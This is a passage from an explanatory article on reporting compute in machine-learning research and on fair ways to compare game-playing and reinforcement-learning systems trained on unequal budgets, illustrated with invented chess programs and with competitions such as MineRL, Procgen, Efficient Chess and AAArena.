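But Sutton's argument is about which methods will win, and it doesn't mean that every experiment has to be large. A small lab can test whether a method makes good use of extra compute by running it at several sizes, as Jones did with Hex boards. Built-in knowledge can also help anyone whose budget is fixed. KataGo's Go-specific techniques cut the compute it needed by a factor of about 2.6, which mattered to a team with 27 GPUs whether or not the advantage would last.

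Obando-Ceron and Castro's test of squared error is a sensible way to combine the two approaches. They searched on problems where a failed experiment used little compute, and used Atari only to check the most surprising result. Even so, each combination they tested on 60 games took about 1,500 GPU-days, at their estimate of five days a run, which few university labs could have paid for.

### What authors disclose about compute

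A reader needs to know how much compute a result took before deciding whether to repeat it, but authors often don't report it. Chen and colleagues found that the share of language-processing papers that gave both the type and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found much lower figures in papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. Only 16.5% gave the number of GPUs, and only 24.2% gave the type. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers extracted the numbers with a language model that missed some. In 312 papers that people also checked, the model found a GPU count in 116 and the people found one in 172. Reporting was more common at conferences that enforced disclosure rules.

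Published GPU counts also tend to be too low. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published count with the one the first author gave them. The author's count was higher in 46% of cases, lower in 15% and the same in 39%. Some authors explained that the extra GPUs had run experiments they left out of the paper.

The computer vision conference CVPR introduced a compute form for all submissions in 2026. Authors must describe their hardware, which takes about five minutes. They can also choose to report the compute needed to reproduce their main result, the total used in development (including failed attempts) and their training logs. Reviewers never see the form, and it has no effect on acceptance. Authors who can't or don't want to share their data can submit an explanation instead.

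Only the hardware section of the form is mandatory, so the required answers could be the same for a project that used eight A100s for a day and one that used them for a year. Unless the researchers also fill in the optional parts, another lab can't tell from the form whether it could afford to repeat the work.

CVPR's program committee released a report on the data in October 2026. According to *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), a newsletter post by someone who attended the conference, acceptance correlated strongly with the number of GPUs. The writer thinks this is mainly because labs with more GPUs can run more experiments and are therefore more likely to find something that works. This is plausible, but well-equipped labs may also have more staff and more experienced researchers. Hao and colleagues saw a much weaker pattern at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Rejected papers there used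 fewer GPUs on average, but the GPU counts of accepted and rejected papers overlapped almost completely.

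## Ways to compare systems with unequal budgets

Few labs can repeat a large training run, so most comparisons between small and large systems rely on scores from different budgets. Take two invented chess programs, Wren and Condor. Wren's developers trained it on 1 unit of compute, and it has an Elo rating of 1,500. Condor's developers used 1,000 units and reached 2,500. Both teams also tested other budgets, with these invented results:

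| Training compute | Wren | Condor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1,500 | 900 |
| 10 units | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| 100 units | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 1,000 units | 2,100 | 2,500 |

Condor's headline rating is 1,000 points higher, but that alone doesn't show whether it has a better method or only a bigger budget. Five other ways of comparing the systems are fairer, and they lead to different conclusions.

| Design | Verdict on Wren and Condor | Question it answers |
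|---|---|---|
| Matched budget | Wren leads by 600 at 1 unit, Condor by 400 at 1,000 | Which is stronger on this budget? |
| Fixed target | Wren needs a tenth of Condor's compute to reach 1,500; Condor needs a tenth of Wren's to reach 2,100 | How much compute does this level of play take? |
| Whole curve | Wren is better up to about 56 units, Condor beyond that | Which is the better choice at each budget? |
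| Extrapolation | Runs at 1 and 10 units predict that Condor will lead by 300 at 1,000 | Which would probably win on a budget nobody has tried? |
| Retuned baseline | Wren beats the baseline by 200 at 1 unit, Condor by 50 at 1,000 | How much did the new method add? |

The baseline in the last row is an older program that both teams modified. It reaches 1,300 at 1 unit and 2,450 at 1,000 units, with its settings retuned for each budget.

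### Matching the budget

A matched-budget comparison suits someone with a fixed amount of a resource. The easiest way to bias it is to choose budgets that favor one system. If Wren's developers published only the results at 1 and 10 units, and Condor's only those at 100 and 1,000, each team would win every comparison it showed.

Researchers can also choose which resource to match. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) gave every method 200,000 steps on simulated tasks that included diabetes treatment. PPO made about 1,000 learning updates, while methods that replay old steps made about 195,000. The paper therefore doesn't present PPO's poor result as a failure of the approach. *RobustRLlib* (2026) gives PPO 2 million steps and SAC, a method that replays old steps, only 1 million. PPO learns less from each step but also needs less computation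 for it, so the extra steps don't give it an advantage in training time.

Matching compute is harder when one system trains in advance and the other only searches. *Maximising the Set-Piece Return* (2026) compares a trained agent with search methods at planning corner kicks in football. One test gives the search methods as much compute as the agent uses to plan one corner, and the agent clearly outperforms them. The other gives them the equivalent of the agent's 2.5 million training steps, divided among the test corners. The smaller search budget is the relevant comparison for a club that needs quick plans for many corners, and the larger one is relevant for a club that will only ever plan a few.

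### A compute unit for AVI and AlphaZero

In their comparison of approximate value iteration (AVI) with AlphaZero, Boige and colleagues matched the network body and learning code as well as the numbers of positions and updates. The compute for choosing moves in self-play still differed, so they reported it in a common unit:

compute = forward passes + 3 × backward passes

By a rough calculation from the listed settings for Connect Four, AlphaZero with 512 simulations per move used about 23 times as much compute as AVI. Each method collected about 154 million positions and learned from each one four times on average, which makes 614 million training examples. Counting a forward pass as one unit, the forward and backward passes for each example take about four units, so learning took about 2.5 billion units for either method. To choose moves, AVI needed at most 7 forward passes per position,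 or 1.1 billion in all, while AlphaZero needed 79 billion. The totals are 3.5 billion units for AVI and 81 billion for AlphaZero.

The factor of 3 is an approximation. With Epoch AI's factor of 2, the ratio would be about 28. The unit also excludes the computation used to build search trees, which would add to AlphaZero's total.

Perfect solvers exist for Connect Four and for Hex on a small board, so Boige and colleagues could also count mistakes directly. AVI estimated the value of positions more accurately than AlphaZero at any of five search settings, from 32 to 512 simulations. In games against the Hex solver, AVI turned winning positions into losing ones less often than every version of AlphaZero. In Connect Four, AVI was close to the strongest versions of AlphaZero.

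Replacing AlphaZero's value estimates with AVI's, while keeping its policy and search, produced a player that made fewer errors in both games. The same swap strengthened MiniZero, a separate AlphaZero-style program, at Othello and 9×9 Go, although AVI alone had lost to MiniZero at both. AVI's weakness on larger boards therefore seems to come mainly from looking only one move ahead, since its value estimates were good enough to improve a stronger player.

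To check whether their own AlphaZero was weak, Boige and colleagues tested AlphaZero.jl, an independently developed Connect Four player, which did about as well as their best version. They kept it out of the main comparison because it has a different type of network, merges identical positions in its memory and trained on a different budget. Such a test is good practice because an outside program can show that a baseline is reasonably strong even when it can't show which method is better.

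### Fixing the target

A fixed-target comparison suits someone who needs a certain level of play and wants to know how large a budget it requires. Developers can choose a target that favors their own system, because Wren looks more efficient at 1,500 and Condor at 2,100.

Developers can also stop training when a test happens to overrate their system. Suppose Wren's developers test it often and stop when its rating first reaches 1,800. If the tests can be off by 50 points either way, they will probably stop too early. At Wren's rate of 300 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, overrating it by 50 points makes the compute needed look about a third smaller. KataGo and Ataraxos are more convincing because they clearly beat their reference opponents rather than just matching them.

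AVI's Connect Four result against AlphaZero is almost a fixed-target comparison, but AVI fell slightly short of the target, by more than the margin of error.

### Drawing the whole curve

With scores at several budgets, we can plot each system's strength against its compute and look for undominated results, which are those that no other result matches or beats with the same compute or less. Wren's results at 1 and 10 units and Condor's at 100 and 1,000 are undominated. If the ratings rise steadily between the tested budgets, the two curves cross at about 56 units, so within the tested range Wren is the stronger choice below that budget and Condor above it.

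Neumann and Gros built such curves for Connect Four and for Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They trained networks of many sizes six times each and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. Each network kept improving well after a larger network had replaced it as the best player available for the same compute. A comparison that includes only fully trained systems can therefore miss most of the undominated ones.

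The curve is harder to manipulate than a comparison at a single budget, but the undominated set favors whoever runs more experiments, because it keeps only the best results. Neumann and Gros checked for this by averaging the six runs of each network, and the curve's slope barely changed. The choice of resource also matters. When they gave every player the same play-time compute, larger networks could run fewer simulations per move, and beyond a certain size, making the network larger no longer improved its play.

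### Extrapolating with a scaling law

A lab that can use only 10 units would see Wren beat Condor in both of its experiments. But the tenfold increase raised Wren's rating by 300 points and Condor's by 600, so a straight line through each program's two ratings predicts a tie at 100 units and a Condor lead after that. The lines predict the right winner at 1,000 units, but the predicted ratings, 2,400 for Wren and 2,700 for Condor, are too high because each program's gains shrank later.

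Neumann and Gros found that the ratings of their AlphaZero players do follow straight lines over a wide range. If Elo rises by c points for every tenfold increase in a resource X, the Elo formula gives player i's expected score against player j as

1 / (1 + (X_j / X_i)^α), where α = c / 400

Playing strength is then a power law in the resource, with exponent α. They fitted exponents for network size, training each network long enough that training length did not limit its strength, and for training compute, using the best network size at each budget.

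| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against network size | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Strength against training compute | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best network size against training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

An exponent of 0.55 means that ten times the compute adds 220 Elo, so the player with more compute should score 78%. With twice the compute, it should score 59%. The last row follows from the other two. If strength grows as size^0.88 and as compute^0.55, the best size grows as compute^(0.55/0.88), or about compute^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about four times as large.

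The law also gives a rough estimate of how much more compute AVI would need to close its 31-point deficit at Connect Four. If AVI improved by 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, as AlphaZero does, it would need about 1.4 times as much as it uses now, which is still about a seventeenth of AlphaZero's compute. Nobody has tested whether AVI follows that law.

Several things limit how far these laws reach:

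- The straight lines end at perfect play. Neumann and Gros left out of the network-size fit any Connect Four player within 10 Elo of a perfect solver.
- In Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, the largest networks played worse than smaller ones. Neumann and Gros suspect that the way the network received the board was to blame.
- They deliberately left most settings at their defaults. In language models, better settings changed the published exponents, and the same could happen here.
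- The exponent varies between games and designs. Jones's results for Hex work out to about 1.3, more than twice the figure for Connect Four, and the reason is unclear.

AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero also fall far below the fitted line for network size. If the Connect Four and Pentago law applied to Go and chess, DeepMind could have used networks up to a hundred times larger and trained stronger players with the same compute. Neumann and Gros point out that the games and the type of network are very different from those used to fit the law, and that a smaller network runs faster in a timed match.

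Extrapolation is easy to game because a team can choose which points to fit. A line through Wren's ratings at 1 and 10 units predicts a rating of 2,700 at 10,000 units, while a line through its ratings at 100 and 1,000 units predicts 2,200. A forecast is more trustworthy if the team fitted it to small runs and published it before testing it on a larger one.

### Comparing each system with a retuned baseline

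When two systems can't be run on the same budget, each team can still run an older method on its own budget as a baseline and measure how much the new system improves on it. With its old settings, the baseline in the example reaches only 1,100 at 1 unit and 2,100 at 1,000 units, so Wren and Condor both appear to lead it by 400. Retuning the baseline cuts those leads to 200 and 50. Condor is still the stronger program, but most of its apparent improvement came from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

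A 2020 competition on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, shows how large this effect can be. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) gives normalized scores between 0 and 1 for the finalists and for the organizers' own PPO baseline.

| Entry | Sample-efficiency score | Score on unseen levels |
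|---|---|---|
| Organizers' PPO | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| PPO retuned by the team MSRL | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Winning entry, from the team TRI | 0.77 | 0.61 |

MSRL kept the basic PPO algorithm but changed the settings, enlarged the network and added a penalty on large parameters. These changes alone closed about three-quarters of the gap in sample efficiency between the organizers' baseline and the winner, and about four-fifths of the gap on unseen levels. Comparing the winning method only with the organizers' PPO would have made its sample-efficiency gain look about four times as large as its gain over a well-tuned PPO.

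Retuning baselines at the budget being compared isn't always enough, because a baseline that uses less compute may be stronger than one that uses more. *Learning When to Think* (2026) tested a method that decides how much internal computation to do before each action, up to a cap. The method was ahead of baselines trained and chosen separately for each cap on 8, 10 and 9 of 12 tasks at caps of 2, 4 and 8, respectively. It was ahead of the strongest baseline at the same cap or any lower one on 6, 8 and 7 tasks. On two tasks, the baselines with the least computation were the strongest throughout.

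The simplest way to game this design is to tune the baseline less thoroughly than the new method. A reader can check for this only if the paper reports both tuning budgets.

### Competitions that cap resources

Competition organizers can enforce a matched budget instead of relying on each team to report what it used, but entrants then put their effort into whatever the rules don't cap.

| Competition | Capped | Not capped |
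|---|---|---|
| MineRL, 2019 to 2021 | 8 million steps, and four to six days on set hardware | Recordings of human play, and tuning beforehand |
| Procgen, 2020 | 8 million steps, and two hours on one V100 | Tuning beforehand |
| Efficient Chess, 2024 to 2025 | Program size, memory and processor | Training and tuning |
| AAArena, 2026 | Test matches | Reasoning between matches |

MineRL asked teams to train an agent to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools. Training was capped at 8 million steps, or about 111 hours of play. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that skipped frames counted toward the cap in the 2019 edition. The organizers retrained every finalist's agent from scratch and deleted any file over 4 MB, so that nobody could submit a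 network trained in advance.

The cap favored systems that learned from human play. The second-placed team in 2019 learned entirely from recordings and used none of its 8 million steps. By 2020 the organizers were supplying 60 million frames of human play, 7.5 times the cap (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*).

Entrants also simplified the game. All of the top nine teams in 2019 shortened the list of possible actions, often by dropping those that people rarely used. For 2020, the organizers scrambled the actions into meaningless numbers to prevent this hand-engineering. Many teams then sorted the recorded human actions into groups and let the agent choose among the groups, which gave them a short list again.

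In 2021, the MineRL organizers added an open track with no limits on compute or hand-written rules. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports a top score of 76.97 on the capped track and 645.55 on the open one. The open winner trained on 2.5 billion frames, about 310 times the capped track's limit, and found a diamond in 21 of 100 games. It also used actions and rewards that its developers had designed for Minecraft, so compute doesn't explain the whole gap. X3, which won the capped track, scored 442.38 on the open track by using a script for everything except chopping down trees.

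Limits on samples and machine time can favor different methods. An entry in the Procgen competition had to process more than 1,100 steps a second, learning included, to use all 8 million steps within two hours. Some entrants tried networks with memory, which were too slow. Others tried auxiliary tasks like those that help on Atari 100k, but the extra computation left time for far fewer steps. The time limit therefore favored methods that computed little per step, even though the competition's stated aim was sample efficiency.

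The Procgen organizers trained each finalist three times and counted the best result. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so this rule favored methods whose scores varied more between runs. Almost all the entrants tuned their settings, and MSRL ran a series of searches on a commercial cloud service. None of this tuning counted toward the cap.

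The Efficient Chess challenge, which FIDE (the International Chess Federation) and Google launched on the competition site Kaggle, limited the finished program instead. A summary of the rules in Pope's forum thread, *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge*, lists a 64 KB program, 5 MB of memory and one processor core. Even at one byte per parameter, 64 KB would hold only about a hundredth of Braun's chess network. These limits reward compact code and very small networks, but a team could use any amount of compute to find the best program that fits.

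In *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (2024), chess programmers soon looked for what the rules would allow. They discussed using a ready-made Python library to list legal moves, which would save writing that code, and submitting a compiled C++ program, which would probably run faster.

AAArena caps the number of test matches for AI agents that write game-playing programs. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 128 small matches against opponents of its choice and 16 evaluations against a full pool of programs written by people. Opus 5.5 reached first place in six of the 12 games, and no other model did so in more than four.

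Reasoning between matches doesn't count toward the cap, as in the ARC Prize tests. Every model ran at its highest reasoning setting, so the cap doesn't show which one used the least compute. The score is the best of up to 16 evaluations, which hides revisions that made a program worse. GLM-5.3 fell to 46th and 43rd place in the game Dorado with revisions it later abandoned, but still finished second. Opus also ran in different software from the other models, so its lead reflects both the model and the software.

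### What a paper needs to report

Other researchers can place a new result among older ones if the paper gives:

- scores at several budgets, with the number of runs at each and whether the score is an average or a maximum
- environment steps, frames per step, and any demonstrations or earlier training
- training compute in device-hours on a named chip, and whether it includes self-play and running the game
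- play-time compute per move in every match or test
- the tuning budget for the new method and for each baseline
- for a fitted scaling law, the range of budgets it covers and any results the authors left out
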